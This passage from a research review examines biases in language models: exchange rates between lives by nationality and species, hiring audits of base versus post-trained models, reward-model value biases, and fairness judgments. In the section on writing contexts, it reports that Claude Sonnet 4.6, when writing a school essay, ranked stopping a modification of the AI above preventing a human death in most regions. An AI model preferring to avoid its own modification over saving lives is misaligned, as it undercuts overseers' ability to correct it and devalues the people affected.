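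As in the car dilemmas, a habit of choosing one label can hide real preferences even in a balanced test. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a sign of indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) instead treats a model that sticks to one position as unusable, and so excludes DeepSeek from a comparison between languages. For the other eight models, translating 18 dilemmas into English changed choice rates by about 20 percentage points on average and reversed between two and six preferences per model. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that their models' preferences were consistent across seven languages.

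### The same choice in a news article or a school essay

Trhlik and colleagues examined whether a model's preferences change with its task. They told five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and that the piece required a choice between two outcomes. In a fifth condition, the models got only the question. The 50 outcomes included averting a death in each of seven world regions, receiving money, saving animals and stopping a modification of the AI itself.

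The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts (average correlation 0.96), since models preferred saving a life to receiving money whatever they were writing. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and outcomes about human life were among the less stable. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a modification of the AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

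For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure is not quite comparable with the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, because Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" fixed at zero, instead of finding the number of lives at which two options balance. The pairs also include money, animals and AI systems. If an outcome's utility is close to zero, a tiny change in it can multiply the ratio, which may be why one pair in 20 shifted by a factor of about 38 or more.

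Some of the variation is probably also due to chance, because the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if context has no effect. Trhlik and colleagues found that context mattered much more than paraphrasing or random variation, but they tested this on rankings of countries by traits such as culture and democracy. The study therefore supports the claim that a model's rankings depend on its task more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of how much exchange rates between lives shift. A shift from ten to four would still leave the same group ahead.

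### What people do when nationality or species matters

Experiments on people show that nationality affects whom they would sacrifice, but the results don't give an exchange rate between lives. The psychologists Białek and Fugelsang report three experiments with 558 people. When several people of one nationality were in danger, participants preferred to save them by sacrificing someone of that same nationality rather than a foreigner (Medical Xpress, 2018). They seemed to regard compatriots as interchangeable, but not people of the same age. Nationality did not affect their choices when a dilemma did not require exchanging lives.

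This preference is about whether the person who dies belongs to the group in danger, not which nationality the participant values more. The same participant might sacrifice a Canadian to save Canadians and a Mexican to save Mexicans. If a study included only one of these choices, the answer could look like a bias against Canadians or Mexicans.

The evidence on species is closer to a matched comparison. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 a set of dilemmas that other researchers had given to adults and children. Two boats are sinking, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, and the respondent can save only one boat or answer "can't decide". Each boat holds 1 to 100 individuals. Someone who saves one human over ten dogs, but 100 dogs over one human, has an exchange rate between 10 and 100 dogs per human.

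The models chose one human over several animals more often than people did. But in other comparisons, Jotautaitė and colleagues found that the models favored humans less than people did. The models agreed slightly less than people with statements such as the claim that humans may use animals however they want. When a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. In earlier research, most adults would save a human stranger over a chimpanzee even if the chimpanzee was equally or more intelligent.

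Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models value mental capacity rather than species. That would explain both results if the models assumed the people in the boat had more mental capacity than the dogs. However, the human answers come from earlier studies, and the researchers assume the models had seen the questionnaires in training.

No study seems to have given people and models the same exchange-rate questions about nationality, race or sex, so it is not yet established whether models amplify or invert human biases about these groups. GPT-4o would invert Americans' bias if Americans favoured other Americans, but they might instead favour people in poorer countries or treat everyone equally, especially if they had a neutral option.

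### Choosing a life for oneself

The nearest matched study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), asks people which of two lives they would prefer to live. The researchers wrote 28 short life stories, each covering a person's work, family, friendships and death. They randomly varied details such as income and age at death, then showed pairs to a broad sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4. The main analysis covers 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. The researchers questioned the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned them in training.

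Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. The model could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other because people's answers are noisy. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people truly preferred in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it.

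The study also measures how much income a respondent would give up for another benefit. Dividing the weight that GPT-5.4 gave each benefit by the weight it gave income, and comparing the result with people's, gives these differences:

| Value relative to income | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A longer life | 45% higher than people's | 127% higher than people's |
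| Avoiding hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

Only the 127% difference is statistically significant. Reasoning made the model better at predicting which story people would choose but worse at matching how they trade income against length of life. The study also includes a matched comparison between people and GPT-5.4 on a clear bias, the effect of which story came first. Without reasoning, order affected GPT-5.4 about five times as much as it affected people, and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, it affected the model 1.7 times as much as people, and in the same direction.

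These results give little evidence about whom a model would save, because nobody loses anything when a respondent picks the more attractive life. A person may prefer to live to 90 rather than 60 without thinking that a 90-year-old's life is worth more than a 60-year-old's. Most people would rather be rich and healthy than poor and ill, but when deciding whom to help, they may choose the poor and ill person because that person needs help more. The stories in each pair also had protagonists of the same sex, so the choices cannot reveal a preference for women or men.

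GPT-5.4 also had to answer as an American would. A model might accurately predict people's choices in that role but choose differently when asked for its own decision.

### A design that would give an answer

Researchers could settle the matter by asking people and current models the same questions about which of two equally ill groups should get medicine when there is enough for only one group. Each question would state that the untreated group will die. Group sizes would range from one to perhaps 1,000 people, so that researchers could tell a strong preference between countries from a weak response to numbers. Half of the respondents would have to choose a group, and the other half could also let a lottery decide.

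The researchers would need to present every pair to the models in both orders, with different labels and in several languages. The models should answer once for themselves and once as a typical person, and some questions should be part of a realistic task such as dividing a charity's budget. The researchers should also fit a separate curve for each human participant, because opposite preferences could cancel out in the average.

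The sample should include people from several of the countries in the questions, since the result of the comparison could depend on whose answers form the baseline. Suppose Americans and Nigerians each valued one life from their own country as much as two from the other. A model that valued one Nigerian life as much as two American lives would then match the Nigerians' bias and reverse the Americans'.

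## Where the models' asymmetries come from

Models sometimes share a human preference, sometimes exaggerate it and sometimes reverse it. There are four main explanations, and they make different predictions.

The first explanation is that a model copies its preferences from text that people wrote. Its bias should then have the same direction as people's, and the base model should already have it. The second is that post-training creates the bias. In that case the base model should lack it, and the assistant's bias may well run against people's, since companies train assistants not to disparage minorities. A third possibility is that the bias comes from how the question is asked, in which case new labels, options or context should change it. Finally, a model may have learned norms that people profess but do not follow. It would then treat groups equally when a question is openly about equality,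 but unequally when carrying out a task.

| Explanation | Base model | Assistant | If the format changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Biased as people are | Biased as people are | Bias remains |
| Post-training | Little or no bias | Biased, often in reverse | Bias remains |
| Way of asking | Depends on format | Depends on format | Bias changes or disappears |
| Professed norms | No clear prediction | Equal when asked, unequal when acting | Bias grows when equality is not the obvious subject |

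More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

### Base models and assistants as recruiters

The most direct way to separate the first two explanations is to give the same résumés to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Wang, Shen and Thaler did this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), using ten pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families as part of an audit of 29 models. Each model chose between two invented applicants 70,800 times, for jobs in 177 occupations. The applicants had different qualifications, and each résumé stated the person's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability.

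The 20 assistants gave women 13% higher odds of being chosen than otherwise identical men, and Black applicants 8% higher odds than White ones. Disabled applicants had 6% lower odds. Wang and colleagues compare this with a review of 169 correspondence experiments, in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more. Compared with those employers, the models reverse the racial bias, show less bias against disabled people and favor women more strongly. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because an employer can invite both applicants and the models had to pick one. Kline and colleagues also found a much smaller bias against Black applicants, about 8%, in their audit of large American companies.

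In the ten matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These figures sound dramatic because the base models' gaps were tiny. They imply the following chances of beating an otherwise identical opponent:

| Applicant | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% |
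| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The base models did not share employers' bias against Black applicants, so the first explanation fails for race in this test. But the second explanation does not fit perfectly either, because the base models already had slight leanings that post-training enlarged.

Post-training also enlarged nearly all the other effects. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training raised the weight of qualifications such as education and skills to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its original level. If a recruiter tosses a coin for four out of every five decisions, only a fifth of her preference for any group shows in her choices. If she stops tossing coins, every gap grows fivefold, although her preferences have not changed.

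Between the base model and the assistant, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew about fivefold, somewhat more than the weight of qualifications. The disability penalty grew only 2.5-fold, so it shrank relative to qualifications. A disabled applicant still does worse with the assistant than with the base model, but much of that change could come from the assistant choosing less randomly rather than from new prejudice.

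### A penalty for older applicants

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar test on ten other pairs of models, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. They signalled race and gender through names and age through the year of graduation. They changed these details for one applicant, kept the other applicant the same, and showed each pair of applicants in both orders.

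Post-training moved the models' choices by about 1.5 percentage points towards Black applicants and 1.1 towards women. The average shift for race was close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Post-training changed Gemma 3's gap from −7.1 points to −0.2 and Granite 4's from −6.5 to +1.0, where a negative gap is a penalty for Black applicants. Both models seem to have learned a human bias that post-training then removed.

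The effects are similar in size, although a fivefold increase and a shift of about one point may seem to contradict each other. If Wang and colleagues had changed one applicant's details and kept the opponent fixed, they would have found shifts of at most 2.5 points for women and 1.9 points for Black applicants.

Post-training affected age bias more consistently, lowering older applicants' chances in eight of the ten models and by 3.6 points on average. Employers in the audit by Kline and colleagues also disadvantaged older applicants, by 0.6 points. The models' bias has the same direction as the human one, but much of it appeared only in post-training, after the models had learned from human text. Less random choices can't fully explain the change, because they would only multiply an existing gap, and Granite 4's age gap went from 0.0 to −10.0 points.

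Bone and colleagues also examined *checkpoints* of Olmo 3, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. The age penalty grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The same stage most improved the model's ability to pick the better-qualified applicant, so a developer could not simply skip it. The experiment may overstate prejudice about age itself, since the same list of jobs can look sparser for someone who graduated 30 years ago.

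Post-training also made the models agree with each other more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% for the base models to 17.3% for the assistants. Most of the increase reflected agreement about qualifications, but the assistants' rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

Both studies concern hiring. There seems to be no equivalent test of base models and assistants on triage, where the answer could be different. Bone and colleagues cite Itzhak and colleagues, who trace models' cognitive biases mainly to their original training and secondarily to later training.

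### Looking for the cause in training data and inside the model

Olmo 3's post-training data are public, so Wang and colleagues could search them for a reason that disabled applicants fared worst. Of 110,295 safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race. Examples containing arguments for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. The models may therefore have learned to favour the groups with the most such examples in their training data.

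This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only three groups. Slightly more of the examples about equality concerned race than gender, but women had the larger advantage across the assistants. A better test would be to add examples about disability, retrain the model and see whether the penalty disappears.

The researchers also measured how far changing one label in a prompt, such as "White" to "Black", pushed the model's internal state towards choosing that applicant. They repeated the measurement at each layer, or step of processing, before and after post-training. In the largest Olmo 3 model, post-training had little effect in the early layers. By the last layer, it had raised the measurement by 0.440 for race and 0.267 for gender, and lowered it by 0.083 for disability.

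The last figures mostly reflect the model's behaviour, since the internal state at that point almost directly determines the answer. The lack of change in early layers is more informative because it suggests that post-training changed how the model uses information about a group more than how it first processes the label.

Other tests find that associations from the original training survive post-training. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored how much expertise models expressed when a prompt described a person's race, gender or occupation. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same. Naming a relevant occupation changed the scores far more than naming a race or gender did.

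Researchers can also alter a model's internal representation of race directly. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) warns that this technique can reduce a racial gap or manipulate decisions, and that merely telling a model to be fair can produce extreme disparities. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) explores internal changes because prompt instructions proved fragile. When prompts included realistic details, such as a company's culture or a need to be selective, racial and gender biases of up to 12% returned in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests. This fits the third explanation, although the details may have revealed an existing bias instead of creating one.

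### Reward models

The effects of original training and post-training are hard to separate. Developers often train a *reward model* to score answers as human raters would, then train the assistant to earn high scores. But they usually build the reward model from a language model, and the preferences that model learned in its original training can affect the scores.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human ratings. The researchers found matching differences in the base models' word probabilities, and reproduced the effect when they trained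 their own reward models on identical data.

A bias that first appears after post-training may therefore still depend on what the base model learned earlier. The study concerned words about values, so it doesn't show that reward models pass on racial preferences in hiring. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a simple test for such preferences, in which researchers add "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the same answer and check whether its score changes.

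### Whether base models are closer to people

If post-training moves models away from human behaviour, base models should generally predict people's choices better than post-trained ones. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this on Psych-201, a collection of hundreds of psychology experiments with 25.9 million answers from 208,021 people. They gave models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families a transcript of each person's session and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer the person gave.

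Their score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Suppose 60% of people choose the younger of two kidney patients. A model that gives this choice a probability of 60% has an average score of 0.67, while one that gives it 99% scores 1.85. Both models favour the younger patient, but the second scores much worse because it gives only a 1% probability to the choice that 40% of people make.

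Base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. Their average advantage was 0.14 standard deviations over models trained to reason, 0.11 over models trained to follow instructions and 0.07 over models trained to process images. These differences are small but growing. The gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

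Overconfidence can't be the only reason, because the assistants' most likely answer also matched the person's less often. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives the average gap as 0.18 for language tasks, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games.

The main exception is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on psychology experiments. It predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like if the training rewards it.

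A second exception depends on the kind of decision. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base models and assistants. In multi-round games, such as bargaining over money, the base model tracked people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games, the assistant tracked them better about four times as often as the base model did, and in choices between lotteries, about twice as often.

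Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves models towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. The resulting models predict people's behaviour well when it is close to the theory, but badly once people start to retaliate or return favours. Most hiring and kidney vignettes ask for a single decision with no history, so base models may not be closer to people than post-trained models are in those cases. In the cases about blame, reasoning moved the models' judgments of responsibility closer to people's but their allocations further away, which suggests that one measure of human-likeness is not enough.

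Psych-201 includes the Moral Machine and the dilemmas about omission bias, but most of its experiments are about subjects such as learning, risk and language. Its averages support the view that post-training changes behaviour in general, but they are little help in explaining why a model favours one group over another.

### Equal in words, unequal in action

The fourth explanation predicts a gap between a model's statements about groups and its behavior. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) tested six models, now out of date, for this gap. Each model wrote 100 fictional characters for every group, such as women or conservatives, and then acted as each character in situations such as an uncertain flood warning.

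GPT-4o's characters behaved significantly differently by gender, race or political views in 11 of 12 tests. For example, 99 of 100 Asian characters obeyed official advice to stay away from a protest, while no Black or Native American character did. When the researchers described a choice and asked GPT-4o which group the person who made it probably belonged to, it showed a significant bias in only one of 12 tests.

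Li and colleagues then looked for real-world evidence and found enough for six predictions, for example that women evacuate more often than men. GPT-4o's differences ran in the predicted direction in all six. If either direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance only once in 64 attempts, but the only test that was not significant was among the six. It was the one in which men chose to become astronauts more often than women. Li and colleagues also call the models' disparities amplified, although they acknowledge that they could not compare the size of these disparities with that of human ones.

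The contrast between words and actions may partly come from the format. The direct question allowed the answer "unknown", whereas the characters had to choose one of two actions. GPT-4o's preferences between countries also disappeared when it could answer "No preference". The researchers had also asked the model to describe how likely each character was to evacuate, and without these descriptions, the differences by gender and race in the flood scenario disappeared.

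These simulations also measure how a model portrays a group, which is not the same as how it treats the group. A model might write stereotyped Black characters and still give a Black patient the right triage level.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that ten models and 47 people professed in a questionnaire with their choices in dilemmas drawn from Reddit. The correlation was about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people, so both often chose differently from what their stated values would suggest. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because the questionnaire covers what matters in life generally, while a dilemma about a job or a marriage may have little to do with some of those values.

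### Condemning one's own judgment

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tests for hypocrisy more specifically. It takes experiments that Cao and colleagues ran on people in 2019 and repeats them on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The respondent first reads that a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and estimates who is the pilot. The respondent then learns that one of them has spoken to air traffic control, and updates the estimate. People and models both initially assumed that the man was more likely to be the pilot.

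Later in the same session, the respondent reads about a man and a woman who have both performed surgery. Person X says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. People rated this statement slightly negatively, with medians of 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every item, and Claude's was 1. In a related experiment, Claude gave Person X no money but gave 15 cents to someone who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors.

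Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share people's hypocrisy and amplify it. Whether the models contradict themselves depends on a detail in their answers, though. Suppose the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor before anyone mentions surgery, and that half of doctors but only 5% of nurses perform surgery. The chance that a person who operated is the doctor is then

man: (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 96%

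woman: (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 81%.

Person X would be right. But if no nurses perform surgery, the second term in the denominator is zero and both chances are 100%. Person X would then be wrong, no matter how strongly the respondent had expected the doctor to be a man.

In the version of the task about doctors and nurses, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials. People usually gave a figure above 0%. Rating Person X as inaccurate was therefore consistent with the models' own estimates, but less so with people's. These estimates do not explain why the models also rated the statement as so unfair, or why Claude withheld the money. The models also disapproved of similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, whereas people's disapproval varied with the job and was not significant for construction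 workers. The models seem to have applied a norm against gender stereotypes more rigidly than people do.

### Dividing a pirate treasure

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested models' standards of fairness without mentioning race, gender or age. They reused an experiment in which 150 people imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the respondent, who receives items worth $73, or 31% of the total. This share is *proportional* because it is worth at least a quarter of the total to the person who gets it. A division is *envy-free* if nobody would prefer another pirate's share. Weaker standards allow some envy, such as envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other share.

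The models got the same questions in the same order as the people, which makes the comparison unusually close. Some questions asked whether the respondent's share was acceptable. Others offered a swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted declining the swap as a sign that the respondent thought the original share was fair.

| | Agreement with individual people | Finds the share acceptable | Keeps the share when offered a swap |
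|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 30% | 26% |

Han and colleagues conclude that models apply stricter standards than people. The difference was clear when they were asked whether a share was acceptable, especially for models with advanced reasoning. When offered a swap, however, the models kept their share about as often as people did. The models almost always accepted envy-free divisions but much less often accepted divisions that met only weaker standards, which people accepted about half the time.

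The written reasoning of three models helps explain the difference between answers to the two questions. When the models were asked if a share was acceptable, their reasoning often checked whether it was proportional or envy-free. When they were offered a swap, their reasoning mostly focused on what they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. The form of the question can therefore affect which idea of fairness a model applies, as well as how strongly it favours an option. Changing the characters from pirates to siblings or refugees had little systematic effect.

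Larger models did not agree with people more often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, agreed most often, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, least often. In the self-driving car dilemmas, larger models had seemed more human-like, so neither trend supports a general rule.

The models also took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. Some people accepted a worse share to help another pirate, which most models never did. If models learned this norm from people, it is closer to the advice in an economics textbook than to ordinary generosity.

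Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptability, but mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers attribute these results to the small amount of human data, and do not rule out that fine-tuning could work with more data.

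### Why resemblance and reversal are weak evidence

A model's bias that resembles people's can have several sources. In the unbalanced car dilemmas, a habit of answering "Case 2" was enough to produce a preference for the young almost identical to people's. The models' penalty for older job applicants matches employers' behaviour, but much of it first appeared in post-training. People and models can reach the same decision for different reasons. One may act on beliefs about risk, and the other on the weight given to a missed emergency.

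A reversed bias is just as hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues say that post-training overcorrected, so that models which had favoured White applicants came to favour Black ones. Even if they are right about the stage, developers may not have meant to favour anyone. Training a model on many examples that condemn racism might shift its hiring decisions towards Black applicants, even if none of the examples mention hiring. The penalty for disabled applicants also fits poorly with a deliberate plan to help disadvantaged groups, although developers may have paid less attention to disability.

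Even without post-training, a model could accurately copy what people write about hiring and still do the opposite of what employers do. Employers' decisions to ignore applications are rarely written down, while articles and company policies that condemn discrimination are common. The base models that Wang and colleagues tested slightly preferred Black applicants, which would fit this explanation, but the preference is so small that it could have other causes.

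A developer could test the role of post-training by training the same base model twice, with and without the examples about race, and giving both versions the same résumés. Outside researchers could do this with Olmo 3, since its training data are public.
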